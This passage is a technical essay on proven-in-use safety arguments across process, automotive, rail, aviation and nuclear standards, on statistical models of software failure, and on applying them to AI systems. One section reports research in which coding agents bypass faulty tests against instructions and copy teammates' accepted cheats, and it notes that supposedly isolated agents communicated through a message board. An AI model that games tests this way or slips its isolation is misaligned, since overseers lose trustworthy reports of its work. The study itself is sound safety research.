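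Read literally, the exclusion covers only SIL 2 controllers and does not mention fixed-program devices. A flame detector might contain a small neural network whose weights the manufacturer has frozen, and let users adjust only the sensitivity. An operator with hundreds of these detectors and good records could attempt a prior-use claim at SIL 1 or 2. At SIL 3, the operator would also have to show that the manufacturer applied appropriate software standards, and few such standards exist for learned components.

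A general-purpose language model is at the other end of the scale, because its users instruct it in ordinary language and can ask it to do almost anything, including writing and running C++ programs. If full variability rules out prior use for an ordinary computer, it should probably also rule it out for a model that gives its users at least as much freedom. Under the clause, the model would have to meet IEC 61508 instead, but the draft third edition of that standard probably does not cover it.

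A supplier might try to avoid this by fixing the model's instructions and tools, leaving users a few settings, and presenting the product as a fixed-program device. That could work if the inputs were equally restricted. But if the model still reads emails or maintenance reports, their text can change what the model does, so whoever writes them is partly programming it. A pressure transmitter doesn't have this problem, because a pressure reading can't change what the transmitter measures. If the supplier restricted the model's inputs to a few sensor values, there would be little reason to use a general-purpose model.

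### Cars, railways and aircraft

Other industries also accept operating history, but they differ in how much they require and how far it can replace other evidence.

| Industry and rules | Amount of use | Changes to the item | What the record can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants: IEC 61511-1, clause 11.5 | No fixed amount | Operator must justify the claim again | Replace IEC 61508 development evidence, within the limits on SIL and programmability |
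| Cars: ISO 26262-8, clause 14 | Enough to show a target incident rate with 70% confidence | Manufacturer must analyse their impact | Replace development evidence for the part that has the record |
| Railways: EN 50129 | One million hours and two years for SIL 3 and 4 | Supplier must document even minor ones | Support other evidence |
| Aircraft software: DO-178C | No fixed amount; applicant proposes one | Applicant must assess their impact | Help meet specific development objectives |
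| Aircraft hardware: DO-254 | No fixed amount | Much the same as for software | Support design assurance, with additional work at the two highest levels |
| US nuclear plants: dedication of commercial equipment | No fixed amount | Auditors must verify the manufacturer's control of changes if the record stands alone | Usually support other methods |

The car industry sets the most explicit targets. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. For a proven-in-use claim, the rate of incidents must be below 10⁻⁹ per hour at ASIL D, 10⁻⁸ at B and C, and 10⁻⁷ at A. A failure counts as an incident if somebody reports it to the manufacturer, the part caused it, and it could have led to a violation of a safety goal.

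Demonstrating the ASIL D rate with 70% confidence takes about 1.2 billion hours of operation without an incident. That would be impractical for a refinery, but a million cars driven for an hour a day would accumulate it in a little over three years. The weakness of this evidence is that it depends on drivers reporting problems. If they restart the car and forget about the problem, the part will appear more reliable than it is.

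The railway figure of a million hours without failure seems modest beside this, since it cannot establish the failure rate for SIL 3, let alone SIL 4. EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling electronics, lists experience in use as one of several techniques for checking a system, so the million hours make sense as a minimum for equipment that other evidence also supports.

Aviation authorities let the applicant propose how much service is enough. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, examined the rules in DO-178B. DO-178B sets 66 objectives for software whose failure would have the worst consequences, and applicants can use service history as an alternative way to meet some of them. DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011 and kept this option.

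Under DO-178B, service history means an unbroken period of running the software in a known environment and recording successive failures. The period has to be unbroken so that the applicant cannot leave out months with many failures. Whether a record is acceptable depends on version control, the effectiveness of problem reporting, the software's stability and maturity, the relevance of the environment, the actual error rates and the impact of modifications. These criteria largely overlap with Ladkin's conditions for software.

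An aviation committee discussed setting minimum periods of service history that would rise with the criticality of the software, but could not agree. According to Ferrell and Ferrell, the proposals came from software reliability, a field some people did not consider mature. The applicant therefore has to justify in the certification plan both the number of hours and how they are counted. If software runs only during landing, which takes ten minutes of a five-hour flight, counting flight hours would overstate its time in use by a factor of 30.

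Few applicants had used the option by 2002, because it was hard to show that a record was relevant and sufficient. Even a good record provides no direct evidence of how the developers worked, which many of the 66 objectives concern, so an applicant may need to combine several alternative methods. DO-254, the counterpart for electronic hardware, explicitly requires applicants who rely on service experience to provide additional design assurance at levels A and B, the two most critical.

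### Nuclear power and the argument from decades of use

Similarly, US nuclear plants must "dedicate" an ordinary commercial product before using it in a safety system, which means showing that it will perform its safety function as dependably as a product made under a nuclear quality programme. An industry guideline from 1988 gives four methods: testing and inspecting the product, surveying the supplier, watching the product being made, and relying on the performance record of the supplier or product.

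The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the guideline with reservations in Generic Letter 89-02 (1989). It said that plants should rely on a performance record alone only if an audit has confirmed that the manufacturer properly controls changes to design, materials and production. The record must also draw on industry-wide data that apply directly to the product's critical characteristics and intended safety use. For commercial digital equipment, the NRC accepted industry guidance in 1997 that combines operating history with testing and a review of how the supplier develops its software.

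About a decade later, the NRC received the request that Loebl helped review. It came from the company whose software had supposedly run for four or five decades without a failure. His task was to find literature that would give grounds for accepting or rejecting the company's argument. Loebl doesn't name the company or say what the NRC decided, but he shared his notes, compiled largely from other people's work on software safety standards.

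According to the notes, every safety argument infers from a small set of data to circumstances nobody has yet observed, so evidence can support the argument but cannot prove it. They also distinguish reliability from safety, since software can do exactly what its specification requires and still cause an accident if the specification is wrong for its new setting. A record of failure-free operation may therefore show only that the software did what its earlier users wanted.

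The reliability target that a service record has to meet can be uncertain, because estimates of accident frequencies may be credible only to within a factor of 10, or a factor of 100 for very rare accidents. If a hazard turns out to be ten times as frequent as the engineers assumed, the protection against it has to be ten times as reliable, and a record that only just supported the original target would be far too short.

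If the company's software counted as a commercial product, the 1989 conditions applied to it. The company would have needed performance data relevant to how a new reactor would use the software, and an audit of how the company had managed changes over those decades. A statement that the software had never failed provides neither the data nor the audit, though the company could have had both.

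## When software failures can be treated as random events

Even with good data and a clean audit, the company would have needed a reason to expect software that rarely failed in the past to rarely fail in future. Software failures are systematic, so under exactly the same circumstances a program either always fails or never fails. Yet a Route 2S claim needs a failure rate, the kind of measure used for parts that wear out, such as a diaphragm.

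### Fixed faults and random inputs

Littlewood (2015) argues that a fixed program's failures can be treated as random because nobody knows which inputs it will receive next, or when it will receive one that makes it fail. He first wrote this thirty years earlier and repeated it in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message to the mailing list where Ladkin had announced the German proposal.

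The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) explains that a fault in its software caused a failure only when the operator typed a particular unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. The fault had been there from the start, but the failures seemed random to observers.

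Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, explains the statistics with an urn model, which dates back to Jacob Bernoulli's work of 1713. Each run in the software's record adds a ball to the urn, labelled with the input. The ball is white if the software handled that input correctly and black if it failed. Someone then draws balls at random, noting the colour of each and returning it before the next draw. The balls never change colour because the software always responds to a given input in the same way, but the draw is random. If 20 of 10,000 balls are black, each draw has a 0.2% chance of producing a failure. The first failure takes 500 draws on average, but has an 18% chance of occurring within the first 100.

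Inputs can differ in likelihood in the urn model, because common inputs have more balls than rare ones. Ladkin wrote partly to correct a reliability expert who had told the German committee that all inputs must be equally likely. The model requires future inputs to occur in the same proportions as those in the record, and every success or failure to be recorded correctly.

Repeated draws of this sort form a Bernoulli process, a series of separate trials in which the probability of failure, p, stays the same whatever happened before. The probability that the first failure comes on trial k is

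(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × p

This suits functions that act on demand, such as the vessel trip. For functions that run continuously, statisticians use the Poisson process, in which failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of running for t hours without a failure is then

e^(−λt)

A controller that fails at a constant rate of one failure per million hours has a 0.9% chance of failing in any given year. If it survives nine years, its chance of failing in the tenth is still 0.9%, a property called memorylessness. A digital controller works in steps, often hundreds per second, so its failures can also be modelled as a Bernoulli process, with each step as a trial. When the trials are this frequent and the chance of failure at each step is tiny, a Bernoulli process is almost the same as a Poisson process.

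The rate λ is exactly the hourly measure that IEC 61508 uses for continuous functions. The probability p is a looser match for the standard's measure for functions that act on demand. Ladkin's *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* (2017) points out that the standard's average probability of failure on demand measures the fraction of time a function is unavailable, while p also covers incorrect responses.

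### What the model needs

To use a Bernoulli process, engineers need trials that are independent and have a constant probability of failure. They usually get both by returning the software to a known starting state before each trial. If nothing remains in memory from earlier runs, those runs cannot affect the next one.

The Therac-25 broke these conditions too. Operators needed practice before they could type fast enough to trigger the keystroke fault, so the probability of failure rose as they gained experience. In a second fault, the software added one to a variable instead of setting it to a fixed value. The variable occasionally overflowed to zero, which made the software skip its safety checks. The safety of a treatment therefore depended partly on what earlier operations had left in memory.

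The starting-state condition can be met by software that remembers earlier inputs. A function is "stateless" if its output depends only on the current input. A function that acts when a temperature rises too fast is not strictly stateless, because it has to remember earlier readings. But an engineer can treat the series of readings since the last reset as a single input, which makes the function effectively stateless. The engineer must either prove that the software always starts in the same state or detect every exception and leave those runs out of the statistics.

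Nuclear reactor protection systems fit the model best because they face a demand less than once a year and reset after each one. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) gives the example of the Sizewell B reactor in Britain. Its software-based primary protection system was allowed to fail on up to 1 demand in 1,000 because the plant also had a hard-wired backup. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the system met this limit.

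### The operating system with 100 million hours

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) set out these conditions in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* to replace the guidance in Annex D. Assessors had told Ladkin that many developers just wanted to put their operating hours into the formula and read off a SIL. He and Littlewood insist that developers must first show rigorously that each condition holds, and they use an operating system to illustrate what goes wrong when developers skip this step.

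A client wants to run a continuous SIL 3 function on a real-time operating system and has detailed logs of about 10⁸ hours in which the function never failed. SIL 3 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 10⁷ hours, so the record looks more than long enough.

The client's calculation assumes a Poisson process, in which the chance of failure is the same at every moment, a property called memorylessness. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, argues that this assumption is false. The system almost never fails within microseconds of starting, because it would be unusable if it did, but once a fatal sequence of steps has begun, failure is certain. This argument is not very convincing, because memorylessness concerns what can be predicted by someone who knows only that the system has not failed yet, and who therefore doesn't know that a fatal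 sequence has begun. Ladkin also expects that there are ways around his example.

His other argument is stronger. If the system returns to a known state only when it restarts, a trial has to last from start-up to shutdown, and its input is everything the system receives in that time, including the order and relative timing. If each copy ran for a month between restarts, 10⁸ hours would make only about 140,000 trials, and probably no two would have the same input. The client would have to show that future runs will draw on the same tiny fraction of possible inputs with the same frequencies. Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone could do that.

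Even a restart may not clear all of a system's memory. The Linux kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents to seed its random-number generator. Ladkin repeats a story that someone once wrote code to clear this memory, after which the generator stopped working properly. He thinks engineers could plausibly solve this problem, but it shows how easily they can be wrong to assume that a restart returns a system to a known state.

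Annex D nevertheless describes its approach as "particularly appropriate" for operating systems. Ladkin (2016) called that sentence "woefully misleading" in a talk also titled *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*.

### The argument from limit theorems

Hendrik Schäbe, of the certifier TÜV Rheinland, and Jens Braband, of Siemens, think the urn model leads to needlessly restrictive conditions. They consider all the faults in a product together. If there are many faults, each rarely triggered and independent of the others, their combined failures come close to a Poisson process, however the failures from each fault are spaced. Calls to a telephone exchange behave similarly, because each subscriber has habits, but calls from thousands of subscribers arrive more or less at random.

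The underlying result is a theorem Grigelionis published in 1963. In *Two Preprints*, a message to the same mailing list, Jones (2022) applied Le Cam's theorem, a related result, to a program whose many mistakes have different chances of causing a failure.

Under this approach, the software's state can depend on all the input it has received. The outside influences must be random, the pattern of use must stay steady, and somebody must restart the software after a failure. Schäbe and Braband consider it enough for these assumptions to be plausible and approximately true. They want standards committees to set minimum requirements and assessors to make sure that developers meet them.

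The theorem is sound, but it applies to software with many faults, and good safety software may have only one or two serious ones. A single fault can still cause random failures if its trigger occurs at random. A controller whose counter overflows after 49 days fails at a predictable time, so its failures are not random even if they are rare.

The independence assumption also needs care. Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that the effect of doubts about independence ranges from negligible to too large to ignore. A record without failures can even give less confidence than one with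 some. One possible explanation is that if results come in long streaks, an unbroken run of successes may be just one streak.

Instead of making these assumptions, engineers could find out which distribution their data follow and use that, as Jones (2015) suggested in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, a reply to the announcement of Ladkin and Littlewood's paper. This is good advice when there are plenty of failures to study. But a record that supports a safety claim contains few or none, so the case for a model has to come mainly from knowledge of the software and how people use it.

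### Rejecting failure rates altogether

Some engineers, particularly in aviation, think software should not be assigned a failure rate. The aviation standard DO-178C warns that developing software to a given level does not assign it one. Tudor (2015), replying to Littlewood, wrote that software "either works [in the context of use] or it doesn't", and that a messy world does not make its execution random. He wanted software failure rates removed from IEC 61508.

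*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives examples of how the model can mislead. A program that mishandles 29 February and starts running on 1 March 2016 would run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020. Another program fails when its counter overflows after 65,535 successful runs.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that neither example satisfies the model's conditions. If the software resets before each trial, the counter never fills up. In the other example, the date is an input, and a record of past runs contains no future dates. His reply is correct, but it helps only users who know that the program reads the date or keeps a counter.

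Much of this dispute is about emphasis. Tudor and Littlewood agree that the program is fixed and the world is unpredictable, but they disagree about whether to call the resulting failures random. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model might suit a simple interlock without memory, which is close to the reactor example. In his 2016 talk, Ladkin accepted three objections common in aerospace: the necessary records mostly do not exist, the assumptions are too precise to be practical, and the method is easy to misuse.

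Littlewood also disagrees with Schäbe and Braband less than it seems. He says he and Ladkin were not advocating the model for every system. In the 1970s he showed that programs with a complicated internal structure can fail in a nearly Poisson pattern, and Schäbe and Braband cite that work.

Schäbe and Braband disagree with Ladkin and Littlewood about how strictly the conditions must hold. The operating system might pass Schäbe and Braband's test if its workload were steady and its faults rare and independent, but it fails Ladkin and Littlewood's. The stricter view seems right for safety claims, because nobody can tell from a log without failures whether the faults are independent.

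Specialists also disagree about what to do without failure rates. Daniels and Tudor would rely on better requirements and on formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini accept that statistics cannot demonstrate extreme reliability before a system enters service, but they object to abandoning statistics where the targets are more modest. Ladkin adds that avoiding statistics does not help makers of well-proven sensors that predate the standard.

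### What counts as a trial for an AI system

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request can succeed nine times and fail the tenth. This does not in itself prevent their failures from being treated as random events, although Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions, read literally, exclude such models because they require a deterministic program. Schäbe and Braband treat random numbers generated inside the software like random inputs from outside, so each ball in the urn can represent a request together with the random numbers used to answer it. If a model fails 2% of the time on 1% of requests and never fails on the rest, its overall probability of failure is 1 in 5,000.

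An image classifier with frozen weights can fit the model of independent trials well if it receives one picture, returns a label and stores nothing between pictures. It starts every trial in the same state, which the operating system could not do. But successive camera frames are nearly identical, so a thousand frames of one road sign are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

A chatbot that starts every conversation with an empty context also returns to a known state, provided that each trial is a whole conversation. If it keeps notes between conversations, it doesn't return to a known state, and its probability of failure may change as the notes accumulate.

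It is unclear whether an AI agent's chance of failure stays constant throughout a long task. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that it does, measuring task length by the time a human would need. An agent with a half-life of two hours would complete half of its two-hour tasks and a quarter of its four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 40 minutes or less.

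*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that later analyses suggested the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and that Ord has changed his mind and now thinks this is probably true. But the paper argues that success rates across different tasks cannot show whether it is. Suppose an agent has a high, constant failure rate on hard tasks and a low, constant one on easy tasks. The attempts that survive longest are mostly on easy tasks, so the combined rate falls even though neither rate changes. Researchers need repeated runs of the same tasks to tell whether the rate falls within a task.

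Adding up operating hours from many copies of a program treats a million copies running for an hour each as equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. Daniels and Tudor argue that the two are not the same. Ladkin thinks they are practically equivalent, but he counts trials where Daniels and Tudor count hours. He is right if the software resets after each trial. Otherwise, a million one-hour sessions provide no direct evidence about how the software behaves in its second hour.

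Copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same faults, so their operating records can be combined. But their failures may not be independent if they receive the same inputs at the same time. For example, if a thousand agents read the same misleading web page, they may all fail together. In the extreme case, where sessions fall into groups of a thousand and every session in a group has the same outcome, a record of a million sessions contains only a thousand independent trials.

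One copy of a model is also a weak check on another, for the same reason that a spare controller of the same type gives no protection against a software fault. Even a different model may help less than expected. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same tests substantially more often than expected.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

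Agents that read one another's work can also cause one another's failures. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents had instructions not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

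Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% of the agents cheated. A further experiment traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence.

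Once the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap could exist because cheating was easier on some problems, so the controlled experiments are better evidence. In them, adding one accepted cheat to the file raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated.

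Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw six neighbours' previous code, without labels. When honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These results do not apply equally to all models or kinds of work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Even so, the models that copied cheats clearly violated the independence assumption. A record of gpt-5.6-luna working alone would badly underestimate how often it cheats in a team.

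Switching to a new agent removed most of the effect of having seen a cheat accepted. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%.

An operator could therefore treat a whole team of agents as the item and its entire job, from an empty file to the finished work, as one trial. This would make the trials close to independent, but 256 agents working together would count only once, much as months of the operating system's use count as one run. The operator would also have to be sure that the teams are isolated from one another. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through a message board, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's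 *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that undesired behaviour spread among them.

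## How much failure-free use a claim requires

Once engineers have decided what counts as one trial, they can calculate how many failure-free trials a claim requires. The calculation assumes that trials are independent and have a constant chance of failure, and its result is only as reliable as those assumptions.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose the vessel trip has an unknown probability p of failing on each demand. The chance that it survives n demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 100, the trip survives 100 demands 37% of the time, so 100 demands without a failure are weak evidence that p is lower. It survives 300 demands only 5% of the time. An engineer who sees 300 demands without a failure can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 100.

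For any confidence level C, the engineer looks for the n at which the chance of a clean record has fallen to 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so taking logarithms gives

n ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

The required number of failure-free demands is 3.0/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. For a function that runs continuously, setting e^(−λt) equal to 1 − C gives the required failure-free hours, 3.0/λ and 4.6/λ. At one demand a year, a single plant would need 300 years to collect the trip's 300 demands, while 300 similar plants would need one year.

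The confidence level is how often the procedure would give a correct bound if people repeated it many times. Ladkin and Littlewood explain 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its target. Strictly, that reading requires an assumption about how likely each failure probability was before anyone saw the record. If all of them were equally likely, the two readings give almost the same number, so the difference matters little here.

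A product's true failure rate has to be well below the limit for it to have a reasonable chance of passing. If the rate is half the limit, the product gets through the 95% test without a failure only 22% of the time. At a tenth of the limit, it passes 74% of the time.

### Records that contain failures

A record with a few failures can still support a claim if it is longer. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post from a chip maker, explains the formula that ISO 26262 uses:

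t = T × χ²(C; 2f + 2) / 2

Here t is the operating time the team needs, T is the mean time to failure it wants to demonstrate (1/λ), and f is the number of failures it has seen. The χ² term, found in standard tables, is the value that a chi-squared variable with 2f + 2 degrees of freedom stays below with probability C.

With no failures there are two degrees of freedom, and the table gives 5.99 at 95% confidence. Half of that is 3.0, the multiplier in the simpler formula. With one failure there are four degrees of freedom, the table gives 9.49, and the multiplier is 4.7. A team that wants to demonstrate one failure per million hours therefore needs 3.0 million hours with no failures or 4.7 million with one. At 99% confidence, one failure raises the requirement from 4.6 to 6.6 million hours.

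The team has to choose between these plans in advance. If it plans to stop at 3.0 million hours with no failures but continue to 4.7 million if there is one, the product gets two chances to pass. A product exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

In practice, a team often loses its whole record of failure-free use after one failure. Analog Devices reports that some people regard any systematic failure as unacceptable and want the maker to fix the cause and restart the count. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends the same caution for safety-critical software, because a bad fix can make a program worse by an unknown amount.

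### The figures in the standards

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 applies the zero-failure formula to each SIL. The table below gives the totals from the 2000 edition.

| SIL | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |
| 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million | 460 million |
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million | 46 million |
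| 1 | 300 | 460 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

ISO 26262 requires 70% confidence, which lowers the multiplier to 1.2 and the failure-free use to 1.2 billion hours for ASIL D, 120 million for B and C, and 12 million for A. The failure rate for ASIL D is the same 10⁻⁹ per hour that Annex D uses for SIL 4, so the Annex D figure of 3 billion hours is higher only because it is set at 95% confidence. The lower confidence level lets more bad products through, since a part that fails at twice the allowed rate would pass the 70% test 9% of the time and the 95% test 0.25% of the time.

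Published totals of failure-free hours for the same SIL can differ by a factor of ten. Annex D gives 3 million hours for SIL 1 at 95% confidence, whereas Schäbe and Braband give 300,000. For SIL 2, the annex gives 30 million hours and Ladkin and Littlewood's table gives 3 million. All three sources divide the same multiplier by a failure rate, but each SIL covers a band of rates (10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour for SIL 2), and the annex uses the lower end of the band while the others use the upper end.

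Any rate below 10⁻⁶ satisfies SIL 2, so the upper end is right for a complete safety function, but software is only part of one. In the vessel trip, the transmitter, controller and valve share an allowance of 1 failure in 100 demands, and a controller that used all of it would leave no allowance for the valve sticking. Analog Devices suggests that the standard's writers may have chosen the lower end to give a single item 10% of the allowance. That seems a sensible default, but a team that has worked out its item's actual share should use that figure instead. For example, an item allowed 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour would need about 5.7 million hours.

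Scharpf and Goble quote even fewer hours for prior use, such as 1 million for SIL 2. These figures equal the mean time between failures at the upper end of each SIL's failure-rate band, so that many hours without a failure support the rate with only 63% confidence.

Two other discrepancies are simple mistakes. Ladkin (2013) says in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* that SIL 1 requires 300,000 hours for 90% confidence and 460,000 for 95%. Those totals are for 95% and 99%, as his later paper with Littlewood states, and 90% confidence would require 230,000. Analog Devices assumes one demand a year, rounds a year to 10,000 hours, and converts 30 million hours to 30,000 demands. The correct result is 3,000, which matches Annex D's figure for SIL 2.

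Ladkin's essay also illustrates what these totals mean for a business with an imaginary maker of temperature sensors. The maker has 100 units in the field and half a million hours without a failure, enough for SIL 1 at the upper end of the band. A new customer wants SIL 2, which requires 3 million hours. The maker can only ask the customer to come back in two or three years, and the customer buys from a competitor who followed the standard's development rules but keeps much poorer records.

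### Why the strictest targets are out of reach

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Such software fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average, so the first failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Demonstrating the failure rate with 95% confidence would take three times as long as these averages, provided that nothing fails. Projects can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such systems.

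Systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 16 days. Reactor protection comes close to this case, because engineers can simulate demands that the plant would take thousands of years to produce. The Sizewell B system was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, and it takes 46,000 failure-free demands to show this at 99% confidence. According to Littlewood, the experts who licensed it agreed that their evidence supported only 1 in 1,000. Their tests were intensive but not statistically representative of real demands. Testing cannot shorten the wait for flight controls in the same way, because they process ten or more inputs a second and checking each output can take longer than producing it.

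Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from the way software improves during debugging, using data from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure probability fell as programmers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood describes, twelve times as much testing made the mean time to failure less than four times as long. In a study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. A program with 100 such faults would still fail about once every 50 years, and testing a few copies would be unlikely to reveal the faults.

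Another approach is to run three separately written programs and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two of them should fail together about once in several billion hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that joint failures could actually occur once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal one. The developers would then believe that their system was hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

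Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the limit from the other direction by asking how far ahead a clean record lets anyone see. Suppose an assessor starts out with no idea of the failure rate, treats every value as equally likely, and then watches a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. Averaging over the failure rates, weighted by how well each fits the record, gives the chance of surviving another t hours:

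t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a controller that has run for ten years without a failure has only an even chance of running for another ten without one. For a 90% chance of ten more failure-free years, the assessor would need 90 years of failure-free use, and for a 99% chance, 990 years. An assessor who already has good evidence that the failure rate is low can claim more, but most of the extra confidence comes from that evidence.

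These results limit what people can know about a system before they rely on it. They do not show that very reliable software is impossible, and Littlewood notes that some systems have proved extremely reliable in service. A large fleet can eventually accumulate far more hours than laboratory testing. A million devices running continuously would reach the 30 billion hours needed for Butler and Finelli's target in under three and a half years, but their users would have to accept the risk in the meantime.

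### Hours and demands for AI systems

AI services already operate on that scale, so volume is the condition they meet most easily. A service that runs a million tasks a day passes 30,000 demands, Annex D's figure for SIL 3, in about 43 minutes, whereas the vessel trip would need 30,000 years. Ten thousand copies of an agent running continuously pass 30 million hours, the figure for SIL 2, in 125 days. These totals support a claim only if they contain no dangerous failures, and dangerous failures also appear quickly in a busy service. A model that fails dangerously on 1 task in 1,000 will have about 30 such failures in its first 30,000 tasks.

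The totals also depend on what the operator counts. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, a 2020 paper, sets out targets both per use and per hour. Neither unit has an obvious meaning for a language model. A chatbot window can stay open all afternoon while the user types for five minutes, so hours of open sessions would greatly overstate use. Hours of computation are a better measure, but a model's failures depend on the inputs it processes, and faster chips let it process the same inputs in fewer hours.

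Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, deal with a similar problem in self-driving cars, where a monitor checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. Each call to the monitor counts as one demand, however many sensor readings go into it. For a chatbot, the equivalent is a complete answer or conversation. Counting every word the model generates would inflate the total hundreds of times over.

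An agent's tasks vary much more in size. Renaming a file and rebuilding a payment system are both one task, and an operator who counts them equally can improve the apparent failure rate by taking on more easy work. For some claims, a single action is the better unit. For example, if the claim is that the agent never deletes data without permission, each occasion on which it could delete data counts as a demand. The operator can convert an hourly limit to a limit per action by dividing it by the number of actions per hour. An agent that takes 200 actions an hour and must meet a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour can fail on at most 1 in 2 billion actions.

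The Therac-25 shows how much the choice of unit matters. Schäbe and Braband assume that the machines had given about 50,000 treatments before the first overdose in June 1985. They count these as 50,000 operating hours, far too few for SIL 1. If each treatment were counted as a demand instead, the total would exceed Annex D's figure for SIL 3 even at 99% confidence. By January 1987 there had been six overdoses in roughly 100,000 treatments, a failure probability within the SIL 4 band for failures on demand.

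The Therac-25 was unsafe. The on-demand bands are meant for rare demands, but each machine treated about 20 patients a day. Demands on a busy AI service are far more frequent. A service that handles a million tasks a day completes 30,000 in 43 minutes. If none of those fails dangerously, that supports a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, which would still allow up to 100 dangerous failures a day.

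IEC 61508 would judge such a service by its dangerous failures per hour. If the limit applies to each copy, as it would to each plant's controller, the operator can add up the hours of all the copies. If it applies to the service as a whole, each hour counts only once, however many tasks the service completes, and the service would need more than 3,000 years to reach Annex D's 30 million hours. The right reading depends on who bears the risk. A user cares about the chance that one task goes wrong, while a regulator may care about how many people the service harms in a year.

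Littlewood and Strigini's result leads to the same conclusion. A service that has completed 30 million tasks without a dangerous failure, which takes a month at a million tasks a day, has even odds of completing the next 30 million without one. High volume lets an operator make strong claims about a single task, but future tasks accumulate as fast as past ones did, so a month without a dangerous failure provides no more reassurance about the service as a whole than the vessel trip does.

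### When only a few tasks are dangerous

A large total can also consist almost entirely of tasks that could not have caused serious harm. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of an assistant's tasks is dangerous if it goes wrong, such as working out a drug dose or changing the settings of a live control system. The rest are emails, summaries and similar tasks. The first 30,000 tasks include about three dangerous ones. If the assistant gets all three right, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability for such tasks is 63%, so the record is compatible with an assistant that gets most dangerous tasks wrong.

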